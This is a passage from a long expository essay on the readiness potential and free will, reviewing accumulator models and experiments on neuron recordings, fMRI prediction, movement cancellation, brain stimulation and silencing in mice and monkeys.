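Fluctuations in the model are also random only in the sense that the model does not specify their cause. A participant who has been told to be spontaneous might count under her breath, resist an impulse to press at once, or worry that she is being too predictable. Each could affect when she moves, and each would count as noise in the model. Bogler and colleagues therefore think the model cannot rule out that something like a decision happens earlier, because that depends on what the noise is.

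Nobody has yet measured the supposed fluctuations in single trials and linked them to the RP, and the evidence from animals is disputed. Schurger cites recordings from rats in which some neurons behaved like the inputs to an accumulator and others like its output. Bogler and colleagues reply that the input-like neurons predicted how long the rat would wait mainly from their activity near the start of the trial, when a typical accumulator would have received little of its input.

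Simulations at the level of neurons make the stochastic account more plausible. In *Slow ramping emerges from spontaneous fluctuations in spiking neural networks*, Gavenas, Rutishauser and colleagues (2024) built a network of simulated neurons that send one another brief pulses, called spikes. Activity in groups of these neurons spontaneously rose slowly, starting about two seconds before it crossed a threshold. The model implied that neurons whose activity rises together should already have correlated firing before the rise begins, and they found this pattern in recordings from neurons in the human frontal cortex. So a network can produce slow rises without a command to move, but this does not show that the RP arises in this way.

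### Evidence for a more specific process

If the RP came only from fluctuations that happened to reach a threshold, such fluctuations should explain all the activity before a movement. Three experiments have found something they might not explain.

Khalighinejad and colleagues measured how much the EEG varied from trial to trial, as well as its average. In their experiment, 22 people waited for moving dots to appear on a screen and earned two pence for reporting which way the dots moved. The wait could last up to a minute, but people could skip it by pressing two keys at once, which earned them one penny. In other blocks they could skip only when a cross on the screen turned red, with the timing copied from their own earlier skips. This let the researchers compare skips that people chose to make with skips made on cue.

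The EEG became more similar across trials as a skip approached, and from about 1.5 seconds beforehand it did so more strongly for chosen skips than for cued ones. Some of this convergence is unavoidable. The researchers set the voltage to zero at the moment of each press, which removes all variation at that point. However, they did this in both conditions and got consistent results with another baseline. Selecting trials because they end in a press also reduces variation. In the invented table, the values range from 1 to 6 at 2.5 seconds before a press, but only from 6 to 8 at 0.5 seconds before.

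The question is therefore whether the variation shrank more than an accumulator would predict. Khalighinejad and colleagues let the size of the noise, c, change during the trial and fitted the model to each person's average RP. The constant input and the leak were both lower for chosen skips, which should have made the trials more variable. The fitted noise offset this by shrinking before chosen skips, by 0.03 on average, while it grew by 0.02 before cued ones. With these changes, the differences in variability that the model produced correlated with the observed ones at 0.90 across people. They suggest that a reduction in neural noise may be the key event before a self-initiated action.

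The comparison with cued skips is not entirely fair to the original model. People took about 0.7 seconds to respond to the red cross, so brain activity earlier than that preceded the cue and would not be expected to converge. The researchers also fitted the cued skips with an equation that has no term for the cue. A second result avoids some of these problems. The researchers measured variation within single trials, over windows of a tenth of a second, and found that it fell as a chosen skip approached but rose before a cued one. An accumulator's slow drift would contribute little to variation over such short windows. This suggests that some process other than a chance fluctuation is under way before people choose to act, although it might accompany an accumulator rather than replace it.

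A second challenge came from *Do readiness potentials happen all the time?* (Travers, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2020). Schurger was a co-author, even though the paper casts doubt on his own theory, as Discover noted in *The Ghost of Libet Returns*. Travers and colleagues reasoned that if the RP is an average of ongoing fluctuations, similar events should also occur when people aren't moving. They used the average RP as a template and searched existing recordings for stretches that resembled it, either in how the voltage changed over time or in how it was distributed over the scalp.

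Most of the recordings contained several such events that did not lead directly to a movement. But the events were just as common when people were not allowed to make voluntary movements as when they eventually made one. Events that matched the RP's time course matched its scalp distribution poorly, and vice versa. The same search also found RP-like events in simulated noise. Travers and colleagues concluded that the matches were false positives and that the real RP may occur only before self-initiated actions.

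The mismatch in scalp distribution is their strongest evidence. If an accumulator in the motor areas often came close to its threshold and then fell back, its activity should be distributed over the scalp roughly as the RP is. The rest of the argument is weaker. The stochastic model does not imply that single fluctuations look like the averaged curve, and none of the four trials in the invented table looks like it, so a search for copies of the average could miss the relevant events. Because the RP is faint in a single trial, it is also very hard to distinguish a real near miss from a chance resemblance.

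In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) varied whether a button press produced a sound and whether that sound was predictable, which should make no difference to the RP if it is only averaged noise. They had 36 people press the button at their own pace, at least three seconds apart. In some blocks the press usually produced one particular sound, such as a car horn. In others it usually produced one of 48 sounds in an unpredictable order. In a third kind of block it never produced a sound.

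The RP was larger when people could predict exactly which sound would follow their press. This difference appeared in parts of the period starting about 1.35 seconds before the press. The RP did not detectably differ between unpredictable sounds and silence, and the data were about five times as probable if the RP was the same in those two conditions as if it differed. Gärtner and colleagues conclude that the RP partly reflects a specific expectation of what the action will cause.

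An accumulator fed by noise alone would need a further assumption to produce this result, such as that a predictable sound alters the constant input. Expecting the sound might also produce a separate voltage that adds to the RP. Schurger and colleagues note in their review that a similar slow negative shift appears when people wait for an informative stimulus without moving, and that researchers have not settled whether the two signals are distinct.

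The task also differed from Libet's. People pressed about every 3.3 seconds when the minimum interval was 3 seconds, so they were probably timing their presses rather than waiting for an urge. Schurger and colleagues had limited their 2012 model to tasks where people wait much longer than the RP lasts, because at shorter intervals the EEG may well reflect deliberate preparation.

Unlike most studies of the RP, Gärtner and colleagues' experiment changed a cause of the RP, and it offers a hint about the RP's effects. Predictable sounds made the RP larger, but the time between presses stayed almost the same, at 3,292 ms with a predictable sound and 3,290 ms with an unpredictable one. The larger RP therefore does not seem to have made people press sooner, though the three-second minimum left little room for them to do so.

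## Whether early prediction shows that a decision has been made

Averaging can make random drift look like a steady build-up, so some researchers have looked for activity clear enough to predict single decisions. In *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) recorded from electrodes that surgeons had implanted in the brains of 12 people with epilepsy for seven to ten days to find where their seizures began. The patients agreed to do Libet's task on a laptop, pressing a key instead of flexing a wrist.

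The electrodes picked up spikes from 1,019 units, each of which was one neuron or a few that the software could not tell apart. Of these, 760 were in the medial frontal lobe, on the inner surface of the front of the brain. This region includes the supplementary motor area (SMA), the suspected source of the RP.

Fried and colleagues compared each unit's firing rate in the last 400 ms before W, the reported time of the urge, with its rate between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before W. In the medial frontal lobe, 128 of the 760 units (17%) changed their rate, with 55 firing faster and 73 slower. In the temporal lobe, only 20 of 259 changed, about as many as in artificial spike trains unrelated to W. The number of medial frontal units that differed from baseline grew as W approached, from 55 at one second before W to 128 in the last 400 ms.

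The researchers then used a linear classifier, essentially the same tool as a probe. It gives each unit a weight, adds up the weighted spike counts in a 400 ms window, and compares the total with a cutoff. To test prediction at 700 ms before W, they took windows centred on that moment and baseline windows from the same trials, 2.5 to 2.1 seconds before W. They trained the classifier on 70% of the trials and tested whether it could tell the two kinds of window apart in the other 30%, where guessing would be right half the time. With 256 units from the SMA, it was right more than 80% of the time at 700 ms before W and 70% of the time at 980 ms.

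When Fried and colleagues replaced each W with a random moment earlier in the trial, accuracy fell close to chance. The activity is therefore tied to W or to the key press. It is hard to tell which, because W came only 193 ms before the press on average, and the onset of the firing changes correlated about equally with both.

Each "single trial" behind the 80% figure was a composite of many real ones. No patient had 256 units in the SMA, so the researchers pooled units from different patients and sessions and lined them up at W. Random fluctuations in different people's brains partly cancel in a composite, as they do in an average. Suppose some activity differs from its baseline by half a standard deviation. A classifier using one trial will be right about 60% of the time. If it combines 16 independent trials, the random variation shrinks to a quarter, so the difference becomes two standard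 deviations and the classifier is right 84% of the time.

A session in which the researchers recorded 37 units at once is a better guide to what can be predicted from one brain on one occasion. Accuracy in that session was 73% at 500 ms before W, which is still well above chance, and more electrodes in the same brain might improve it.

However, decoding single trials does not remove selection on the outcome, because every window, including the baseline windows, came from data that ended in W and a key press. In the four invented presses from the previous section, activity wandered until it reached 10. If we classify any value of 6 or more as "near a press", we correctly classify all four values from half a second before the press and three of the four from 2.5 seconds before, or seven out of eight. But the test would never count the occasions when the activity reached 6 and fell back.

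Fried and colleagues also moved the window forward in steps of 100 ms, from 3.5 seconds before W to one second after it. They counted W as predicted once the classifier detected it in three out of four consecutive windows. The predicted time was on average 152 ms before the reported one, with a standard deviation of 370 ms, and the classifier missed W in 2% of trials. This test is harder because the classifier could have detected W seconds too early, which it usually did not. But every 4.5-second search period contained W, and the trials were again composites. A full test would run the classifier over long recordings in which the patient mostly does nothing.

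### How often a movement follows the signal

A signal can precede most movements even though a movement seldom follows the signal. Suppose a detector gives a signal before 80% of movements and a false alarm in 10% of the windows where no movement follows. Suppose also that the person moves in 5% of windows. In 1,000 windows, we would expect the following:

| | Movement follows | No movement follows | Total |
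|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No signal | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The signal precedes 40 of the 50 movements, or 80%, but a movement follows only 40 of the 135 signals, or about 30%. Most signals are false alarms because windows without a movement are 19 times as common as windows with one. For a movement to follow 80% of signals, the share of movement-free windows that contain a signal would have to fall from 10% to about 1%.

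This is easy to overlook because researchers usually test a classifier on equal numbers of windows of each kind. On such a test, a movement would follow 89% of the same detector's signals. The 80% accuracy that Fried and colleagues reported might mean 80% hits and 20% false alarms. If so, and if people moved in 5% of windows, a movement would follow only 17% of signals. The true figure for those patients could be higher or lower, since nobody measured the false-alarm rate in stretches without a movement.

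*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* likewise objects that RP researchers look for a ramp in the EEG before every movement but don't check whether a movement follows every ramp.

The direction of the prediction matters because if some activity shows that a decision to move has been made, a movement should nearly always follow it. A low rate of movement after detections would not refute the claim by itself, since a poor detector gives signals when the activity is absent. But the low rate would count heavily against the claim if the activity really had risen and then faded without a movement.

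Forward prediction from the EEG has so far worked only over short intervals. *Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) cites a study that predicted movements with 78% accuracy, but only 0.62 seconds ahead on average. The averaged RP begins at least twice as early, so its first half has been of little use for predicting individual movements.

### Predicting left or right seconds ahead

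Much earlier predictions have come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that lag a few seconds behind neural activity. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Chun Siong Soon, Marcel Brass and colleagues asked people to watch a stream of letters that changed every half second. When participants felt the urge, they chose the left or right button and pressed it at once. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. By these reports, 88.6% of the decisions came in the last second before the press.

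Soon and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the choice of button from the spatial pattern of activity in small regions of the brain. Activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, predicted the choice seven seconds before people said they had made it. Because the blood signal lags behind neural activity, the neural activity itself may have come up to ten seconds before the reported choice. A region in the parietal cortex, further back, also predicted the choice. Neither region became more active overall, so the information lay only in the pattern. The time of the press was predictable up to five seconds ahead, mainly from the SMA and the area just in front of it.

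These predictions came early, but they were only modestly more accurate than chance, which was 50%. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* puts their accuracy at 55 to 60%. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* describes a later experiment with a more powerful scanner, in which accuracy reached at most 57% before the reported decision.

These results avoid one weakness of the comparison with baseline. Every trial ended in a press, so selecting trials that ended in a press cannot by itself create a difference between left and right presses. Soon and colleagues also checked that the classifier was not picking up traces of the previous trial. The brain probably does contain some information about the choice several seconds before the press.

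But an accuracy of 60% could arise in two ways. The brain might already have settled on a button, in which case a perfect recording would predict the press every time and the errors come from the scanner. Or the brain might only lean towards one button. If its state seven seconds ahead gave a 60% chance of pressing left, even a perfect recording of that state would be right only 60% of the time. The accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases, and in the second the brain had not yet decided.

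Soon and colleagues sometimes wrote that the activity "shapes" a decision, which fits either situation, although their title calls it a determinant. John-Dylan Haynes, the study's senior researcher, and his group were more cautious in a press release carried by the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, saying they did not yet know where the brain made the final decision or whether a person could still reverse a decision that these areas had prepared.

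### When a movement can no longer be cancelled

Haynes later supervised an experiment on whether people can reverse a prepared movement. Schultze-Kraft (2016) describes it in detail in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* and compares the onset of the RP to tipping the first in a row of dominoes. The rest may then have to fall, or the person may still be able to remove one before the last falls. The question bears on commitment, the point after which the action will follow unless something unusual intervenes.

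Twelve people took part, but the researchers dropped two whose RPs were too small for a computer to detect reliably. The other ten played a game with a pedal in front of the right foot. Once a circle on the screen had been green for two seconds, they could press the pedal whenever they liked and win a point. If the circle turned red, they had to hold still, and they lost a point if they pressed anyway.

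At first the circle turned red at random times. The researchers used EEG from this stage to train a classifier to distinguish the last 1.2 seconds before a movement from the 1.2 seconds before a trial began. From then on, the classifier checked the latest EEG every 10 ms and turned the circle red as soon as it detected an RP.

*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review from the same group, reports that people pressed before the red light came on in about two-thirds of trials when its timing was random, but in only one-third when the classifier controlled it. In about 20% of the classifier-controlled trials, they pressed despite the red light, and in about 15% their calf muscle became active but they stopped before completing the press. In the rest, roughly a third, the light turned red and they showed no sign of moving. In these trials, they might have cancelled a movement early, or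 the classifier might have raised a false alarm.

When people did start to move after a red light, the light had almost never come on more than 200 ms before the muscle became active. The classifier may simply have been unable to predict movements earlier than that. To check, the researchers kept the light green on 40% of trials and recorded when the classifier would have turned it red. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 ms before muscle activity. This suggests that when the light did turn red that early, people cancelled the movement without a visible trace.

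Another measure supports this. Certain EEG rhythms weaken before a movement, and this weakening has a different source in the brain from the RP. The researchers found this weakening before the red light on trials without any sign of movement, but only when the classifier, rather than chance, had determined the moment. At least some of these trials were therefore early cancellations.

Schultze-Kraft puts the point of no return at about 200 ms before muscle activity. After that point, people could not avoid starting to move, though they could sometimes stop their foot before it pressed the pedal. The boundary was gradual and probably varies from one movement to the next. *Probing for Intentions*, an article on ways of timing intentions, cites an estimate of 130 ms from an experiment by Matsuhashi and Hallett. Both figures are for the timing of a stop signal. Because people need time to see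 or hear the signal and respond, the process in the brain may remain reversible until somewhat closer to the movement.

An RP begins a second or more before movement, so people could still cancel the movement during most of the RP. Their ability to cancel rules out the view that the RP's onset starts an unstoppable process. It also fits the accumulator model, in which activity crosses the threshold about 150 ms before movement.

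A person may already have decided to move even if a red light can still stop them. Someone who has decided to leave a party, and already has a coat on, may stay if a friend calls out. The red light, like the friend's call, is an unusual intervention, which the definition of commitment allows for. A person can therefore be committed to a movement that is still reversible, and the point of no return sets only the latest time at which commitment could occur.

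To find out whether commitment came earlier, we would need to know how often a movement follows the RP when nobody interferes. The silent trials are the closest measure of this, because the classifier made a prediction and the researchers then waited to see when the person moved. Most predictions came around the start of the movement. But each silent trial continued until the person pressed, so a movement always followed eventually. When a prediction came several seconds before the movement, the classifier might have responded to noise rather than an RP, or the activity might have risen and then faded.

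### Choices with consequences

In all the experiments so far, people had no reason to prefer one option over another. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Uri Maoz and colleagues compared such arbitrary choices with consequential ones, which people had reason to care about. They showed 18 people pairs of charities. In some blocks of trials, people pressed a key to choose which charity they would like to receive $1,000. In other blocks, both charities would receive $500 whichever key they pressed. People took 2.3 seconds on average over the consequential choices and 1 second over the arbitrary ones. Their consequential choices agreed with their earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time, compared with 52% for the arbitrary choices, so they seem to have treated the two differently.

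The size of the RP gave only weak evidence that the RP was absent before consequential choices, but the slope of the voltage gave stronger evidence. In the last second before the press, the voltage fell almost seven times as steeply before arbitrary choices as before consequential ones. For hard consequential choices, between charities that the person had rated similarly, the data were about 11 times as probable if there was no downward trend as if there was one. For easy consequential choices, the data were about three times as probable. The slope also has the advantage of not depending on which stretch of EEG the researchers use as a baseline.

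People pressed the same keys with the same fingers in both conditions. If the RP marked the brain's decision to act, it should have appeared in both. Maoz and colleagues suggest that random fluctuations drive arbitrary choices and therefore produce an RP, while the value of each charity drives consequential choices. Alternatively, weighing up two charities might produce other voltages that mask an RP in the scalp EEG, although the researchers checked for several confounds, including differences in reaction time and eye movements.

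Even if the RP was absent, other brain activity may well predict a consequential choice before a person announces it, because someone who spends two seconds comparing charities presumably comes to favour one before pressing the key. The experiment undermines the use of the RP as a general sign that a decision has been made. It also makes it risky to extend Libet's result from wrist movements to the kinds of choices we hold people responsible for.

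### Asking people whether they are preparing

Researchers can also investigate early activity by interrupting people and asking what they were doing. Gavenas and colleagues told 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press the space bar whenever they felt like it. On some trials, a tone sounded at a random time before they pressed. The students had to stop any movement immediately, and a second later they were asked on screen whether they had been preparing to move when the tone came.

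On average, they said yes on 27% of the interrupted trials, no on 40% and "unsure" on 9%. On the other 24%, they pressed the key even though the tone was a signal not to. The researchers treated a press within 200 ms of the tone as a movement already past the point of no return, and discarded later presses as probable lapses of attention.

In the 20 students who had a visible RP before ordinary movements, the voltage in the quarter second before the tone was about the same whether they went on to say yes or no. The data were 11 times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one. A clear negative shift preceded the presses that people failed to stop, and it resembled the RP before ordinary movements.

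This helps explain why earlier experiments seemed to find an RP when people said they were preparing. One asked people to press immediately if they were preparing when interrupted, so a press they could no longer stop looked the same as a "yes". When Gavenas and colleagues deliberately mixed the failed stops with the "yes" trials, an RP-like shift appeared before the "yes" answers in their data too.

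So the early RP does not seem to track a conscious sense of preparation. Gavenas and colleagues also take the result as evidence against the classic view that the RP starts with an unconscious decision. In their model of that view, people report preparation whenever the tone comes after the unconscious decision, so the voltage should differ between "yes" and "no" trials. But Libet held that people become aware of the decision only some 350 ms after the RP begins, so they might honestly answer "no" if the tone comes soon after the decision. A classic model with this delay would still predict some difference, because the later part of the rise would precede only "yes" answers, but the difference would be concentrated close to the movement.

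The best-fitting model combined a stochastic accumulator with the assumption that people answer according to whether activity keeps rising for a fraction of a second after the tone, rather than its level at the tone. Because each new step in the accumulator is mostly random, the answer depends very little on what happened before the tone. The model predicts that activity after the tone will differ depending on the answer. Gavenas and colleagues found no sign of this difference, though the brain's response to the sound may have hidden it.

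They also acknowledge that people might base their answers on something unrelated to the RP. In that case, every model they tested would predict no difference before the tone, and the result would not favour the accumulator over the other models. One candidate is a rhythm at 12 to 20 cycles per second over the motor cortex, which was weaker before "yes" answers than before "no" answers (p = 0.004). However, the Bayes factor for this difference was 0.71, which is too close to 1 to be clear evidence for or against it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what people can report than about when they decide.

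### A decision in formation

Everything so far is compatible with the early activity being part of a decision that is not yet complete. A jury may take an hour to reach a verdict as its members change their minds one by one. A poll of the jurors after half an hour would predict the verdict better than chance. The jury would not yet have decided, and new evidence could still change the outcome, but the shifts of opinion in the first half hour would be part of how it reached its verdict.

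Fried and colleagues similarly report that more and more neurons change their firing as W approaches. They suggest that the feeling of will arises when the combined activity of these neurons crosses a threshold, but say it remains unclear whether the neural changes cause that feeling. On this account, the decision is a process that lasts from the first change in firing to the threshold, so it would be a mistake to ask at which of those two points it happened.

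The strongest support for this view comes from activity that predicts what a person will do as well as when. Fried and colleagues let three additional patients choose which hand to use, and the activity of 83 units predicted the choice well above chance, which a general rise in readiness to move could not do. Schultze-Kraft also found that movements with a stronger RP took less time to complete, as we would expect if the RP reflects preparation for the movement, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.22). In the last stage of his experiment, he told people that the computer was trying to predict them and asked them to be unpredictable, but their RPs did not change. This result is as ambiguous as the failure to shrink the RP in *Suppress Me if You Can*.

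Supporters of the accumulator model can accept much of this. In their model, too, the early rise helps bring activity to the threshold. If each hand had its own accumulator, and the first to reach the threshold determined which hand moved, activity in the two accumulators would help predict which hand that would be. But supporters would deny that the rise is already directed toward a movement when it begins.

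That disagreement can be tested. In the 2012 accumulator, the chance of reaching the threshold in the next second depends only on the current level of activity, not on whether the activity has been climbing or has just dropped from a higher level. If a decision is forming, a movement should be more likely to follow activity that has been climbing than activity at the same level that has been falling. Slow noise from elsewhere in the brain could produce some of the same effect, so a positive result might not by itself show that a decision was forming. The test would also require continuous recordings that include rises in activity not followed by a movement.

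## What happens when brain activity before a movement is changed

Researchers cannot tell from recordings alone whether the activity before a movement helps to produce it, so they have also tried changing the activity. Surgeons can do this in some awake patients with epilepsy or brain tumours when they pass small currents through electrodes on the brain to find the areas they must avoid damaging.

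### Urges and movements evoked by a current

In *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation* (1991), Fried, Katz and colleagues stimulated 299 sites on the inner surface of the hemispheres in 13 people with epilepsy. This surface includes the SMA, the suspected source of the RP. While the patients named pictures on flash cards, the researchers passed a current between neighbouring electrodes for up to five seconds and raised it in small steps until they saw an effect or reached a limit.

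The current had an effect at 129 sites, and at 81 of them part of the body moved. At 15 sites, in four patients, the current produced an urge to move or a feeling that a movement was about to happen. At another six, patients felt a movement that did not occur. One said, "I feel my arm is moving."

At some of the urge sites, a stronger current produced a movement, but not always the one the patient had felt an urge to make. The movement often involved a part of the limb closer to the trunk, and occasionally a different limb. At other urge sites, a stronger current produced no movement. An urge is therefore not simply a weak version of the movement the same site can produce. Urges also seem to be rare. Trevisi, Eickhoff and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic electrical stimulation mapping of human medial frontal cortex*, reviewed 452 stimulations in 38 patients, and only two of the stimulations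 produced an urge without a movement.

Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, separated the urge to move from the movement more clearly. They stimulated the brains of seven patients during awake brain surgery. Stimulating the lower part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, produced a strong wish to move a hand, arm or foot, or to move the lips and talk. With more current, patients believed they had made the movement, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. In Yong (2009), *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, one patient reports "a desire to lick my lips" at a low current and says "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" at a higher one.

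When Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the premotor cortex, which lies further forward, patients moved their mouths and limbs but firmly denied having done so. One man bent his wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, then said no when the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything. *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* reports that when patients were already moving a hand voluntarily, stimulating the premotor cortex stopped the hand without their realising it. Stimulating an area that processes touch also stopped the hand, but those patients noticed.

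So the wish to move isn't always followed by a movement, and a person can move without it. These experiments leave open whether the wish contributes to an ordinary voluntary movement, because none of them removed the wish from such a movement.

Producing an effect by stimulating a brain area also does not show that the area normally produces that effect. The current might activate the brain's machinery for movement from a place that does not usually activate it. Similarly, a driver with a flat battery can start a car by letting it roll downhill in gear, so that the wheels turn the engine, although the starter motor normally does this.

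The current also differs from natural activity. It excited many neurons together, 50 times a second, whereas the RP reflects a slow change. Its effects can spread along nerve fibres to other areas, and so it can affect movement without acting through the neurons under the electrode. Fried and colleagues found that it stopped speech at ten sites, so we cannot assume that it simply strengthens what an area normally does. The 1991 study shows that a current in or near the likely source of the RP can cause both urges and movements. This makes it plausible that the RP and the felt urge have a common source, but it does not show what the SMA does when someone moves without a current.

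### Silencing neurons for 35 milliseconds

Removing activity is a better test of whether a movement normally depends on it, particularly if the experimenter can choose when to remove it. Monakhov, Wojaczynski and Medina (2026) did this in mice in a July preprint, *Self-timed movement initiation requires rapid sequential coordination of circuits in prefrontal cortex*.

Each mouse saw a green light flash every 300 ms. After 10 to 15 flashes the light stopped, and 200 ms after the next flash should have come, a puff of air hit the mouse's right eye. Over many days, the mice learned to close the eye before the puff. No external signal marked the moment to close it, so they had to keep track of the rhythm and respond when a flash failed to appear.

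A mouse could in principle respond to a missing flash by blinking a fixed time after the last flash. To rule that out, Monakhov and colleagues trained some mice with flashes 150 or 450 ms apart. The time from the last flash to the blink changed with the interval, but the time from the missing flash did not differ significantly between the groups. Mice that learned to respond to the end of a light, without a rhythm, usually blinked 100 to 200 ms after the light ended. Mice trained with flashes 300 ms apart blinked 400 to 500 ms after the last flash, which is 100 to 200 ms after the missing one.

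The researchers silenced neurons with optogenetics, which uses genetic changes to make chosen neurons respond to light. Laser pulses, each 35 ms long, activated inhibitory neurons, which then suppressed their neighbours or targets.

The mice could see the laser, and at first a pulse outside the brain at the moment of the missing flash disrupted the blink, so the light could affect the movement without silencing any neurons. Monakhov and colleagues greatly reduced this effect by training the mice with a blue light flickering at random in the background.

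They first silenced the dentate nucleus, a group of neurons through which the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, sends signals to other areas. Laser pulses in the first 100 ms after the missing flash delayed the blink, and those that began at 70 ms delayed it most. Almost no blinks began during a pulse or in the 30 to 40 ms after it. Silencing the dentate nucleus on the other side of the brain did not delay the blink, which is good evidence that the laser light itself did not cause the delay.

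Silencing the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, instead made the mice blink less often and close the eye less when they did. The remaining blinks came at about the usual time, though some sessions had so few that the experiment could have missed a small delay. A silencing pulse made blinks rarer if it came within about 100 ms before or after the missing flash, but had no detectable effect 300 ms before it or 165 ms after it.

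The comparison here was with trials that had no pulse, so any remaining distraction from the laser would have added to the effect. But the prefrontal laser was at least 20 times weaker than the one in the dentate nucleus, so distraction is unlikely to explain the whole result.

### A signal and a climb

Monakhov and colleagues explain the two effects with a two-step model. When the flash fails to appear, the prefrontal cortex sends a "go" signal to the cerebellum. Activity in the dentate nucleus then rises until it reaches a threshold, and the blink begins. Silencing the prefrontal cortex at the right moment removes the signal, so activity never starts to rise, while silencing the dentate nucleus only interrupts the rise.

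In the fitted model, the go signal comes on average at the moment of the missing flash, with a standard deviation of 38.5 ms. Dentate activity starts at 10 in arbitrary units and has to reach 20. It rises by 0.09 units per ms on average, which takes about 111 ms. A laser pulse stops the rise for 107 ms, three times as long as the pulse lasts. Activity then continues rising from where it stopped, about 2.5 times as fast as before.

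Suppose the go signal comes exactly on time and a pulse begins 70 ms later. Activity has reached 16.3 by then. It stays there until 177 ms and climbs the rest of the way in 16 ms, so the blink begins at about 193 ms, a delay of 82 ms. If the pulse begins at the moment of the missing flash, activity cannot start climbing until 107 ms, but it then climbs the whole way at the faster rate. The blink begins at about 151 ms, a delay of 40 ms. The model therefore reproduces the finding that the later pulse caused the longer delay, but it relies on a speed-up that the researchers fitted to the data and that nothing else in the model explains.

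The model fits the results from the prefrontal cortex less well. A pulse there removes any go signal that would have occurred in the next 93 ms. With the fitted spread, fewer than 1% of go signals would come more than 100 ms after the missing flash, so a pulse starting then should prevent hardly any blinks. Yet Monakhov and colleagues found significantly fewer blinks with a pulse at 100 ms. Perhaps the prefrontal cortex has to stay active for a while after sending the signal, or perhaps the pulse disturbed something else.

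Even so, the experiment supports a much stronger conclusion than recordings could. Recordings might well have shown that activity in both areas predicted the blink. By silencing each area at several moments, the researchers found that one mainly affected whether the mouse blinked and the other mainly affected when it blinked.

In this model, a go signal sets off the climb, as Libet and colleagues thought something must set off the RP. But the missing flash prompts that signal, and people in Libet's task get no such cue. The mouse has also trained on a rhythm for days and has about 200 ms to protect its eye. The whole sequence from missing flash to blink is shorter than the RP's buildup.

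A mouse might also fail to blink because it did not notice that the flash was missing. In that case, silencing the prefrontal cortex would have interfered with keeping time or detecting the omission rather than with starting a movement. Monakhov and colleagues describe the go signal as a response to a violated prediction. They suggest that the cerebellum may be especially important in this task because the mice have to learn a tempo, but they do not rule out a role for the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that many researchers connect with self-initiated movement.

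### A strong predictor that monkeys could do without

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared two areas of the monkey brain and found that the area whose activity better predicted an action was less important for producing it. This is evidence against using how well activity predicts an action to decide where to look for its causes.

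In a study by Katz and colleagues, two macaques watched a moving pattern and then looked at one of two targets to report which way it had moved. The researchers recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), where neurons respond to visual motion, and from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). LIP neurons gradually raised or lowered their firing as the monkey watched, and the change was steeper when the motion was stronger. Because of this pattern, many researchers had thought that LIP neurons accumulate the evidence from MT.

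The researchers measured how well a neuron predicted the monkey's choice by comparing trials with identical motion but different choices. This measure, called choice probability, works like the AUC of a probe, where 0.5 is chance. It averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

They then injected muscimol, a drug that stops nearby neurons from firing. With MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion fell by 68.5%. Their sensitivity returned when the researchers moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not cover. With LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by 3.7% across 21 sessions, which was not significant (p = 0.16), and the monkeys did not start to favour either target.

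Electrodes beside the injection confirmed that the drug had silenced neurons in LIP. In a separate task where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often. LIP activity therefore affected some eye movements, but Katz and colleagues detected no effect on the judgements of motion that it predicted so well.

An area could carry a strong signal about a choice without helping to make the choice if other areas send it the result. Katz and colleagues suggest this kind of feedback, or the monkeys' long training, as possible explanations. Small movements could also contribute to the signal. In *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 50,000 neurons in mice making decisions and found activity related to movement across much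 of the brain. They note that animals often make small movements the task doesn't require, and that these can be biased towards the option the animal is about to choose. The activity of a neuron that responds to such movements will predict the choice even if the neuron plays no part in making it.

*Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* describes a way to separate these possibilities within one brain area. The study measured how well local voltages predicted monkeys' choices, then silenced the neurons there and measured again. Any predictive power that remains must come from signals elsewhere, since the local neurons are no longer firing.

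### Whether the brain had a backup

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that other areas might have compensated for LIP while it was silenced. Testing this would require disabling the backup too, as with the two groups of genes. They tried a version of this in six sessions by putting both targets on the same side, so that the monkeys would rely on one hemisphere and get less help from LIP in the other. Silencing LIP still had no clear effect. They also found no sign that performance began badly and then recovered, within a session or over several sessions.

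Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, did find a recovery. They located the relevant LIP neurons in each of four monkeys, then silenced a volume of cortex about one and a half times as large as in the earlier work. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets appeared first.

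In the first hundred trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. When the evidence favoured that side, they were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 80 to 100% when it favoured the other. The bias then faded and had almost gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. Two of the monkeys were offered treats on both sides at the end of a session and still strongly preferred the unaffected side, so the recovery was specific to the task.

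Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity" and suspect that Katz and colleagues silenced too few neurons to produce the initial bias. The monkeys in Katz and colleagues' study also watched a different kind of motion, which may have given them less reason to add up evidence over time.

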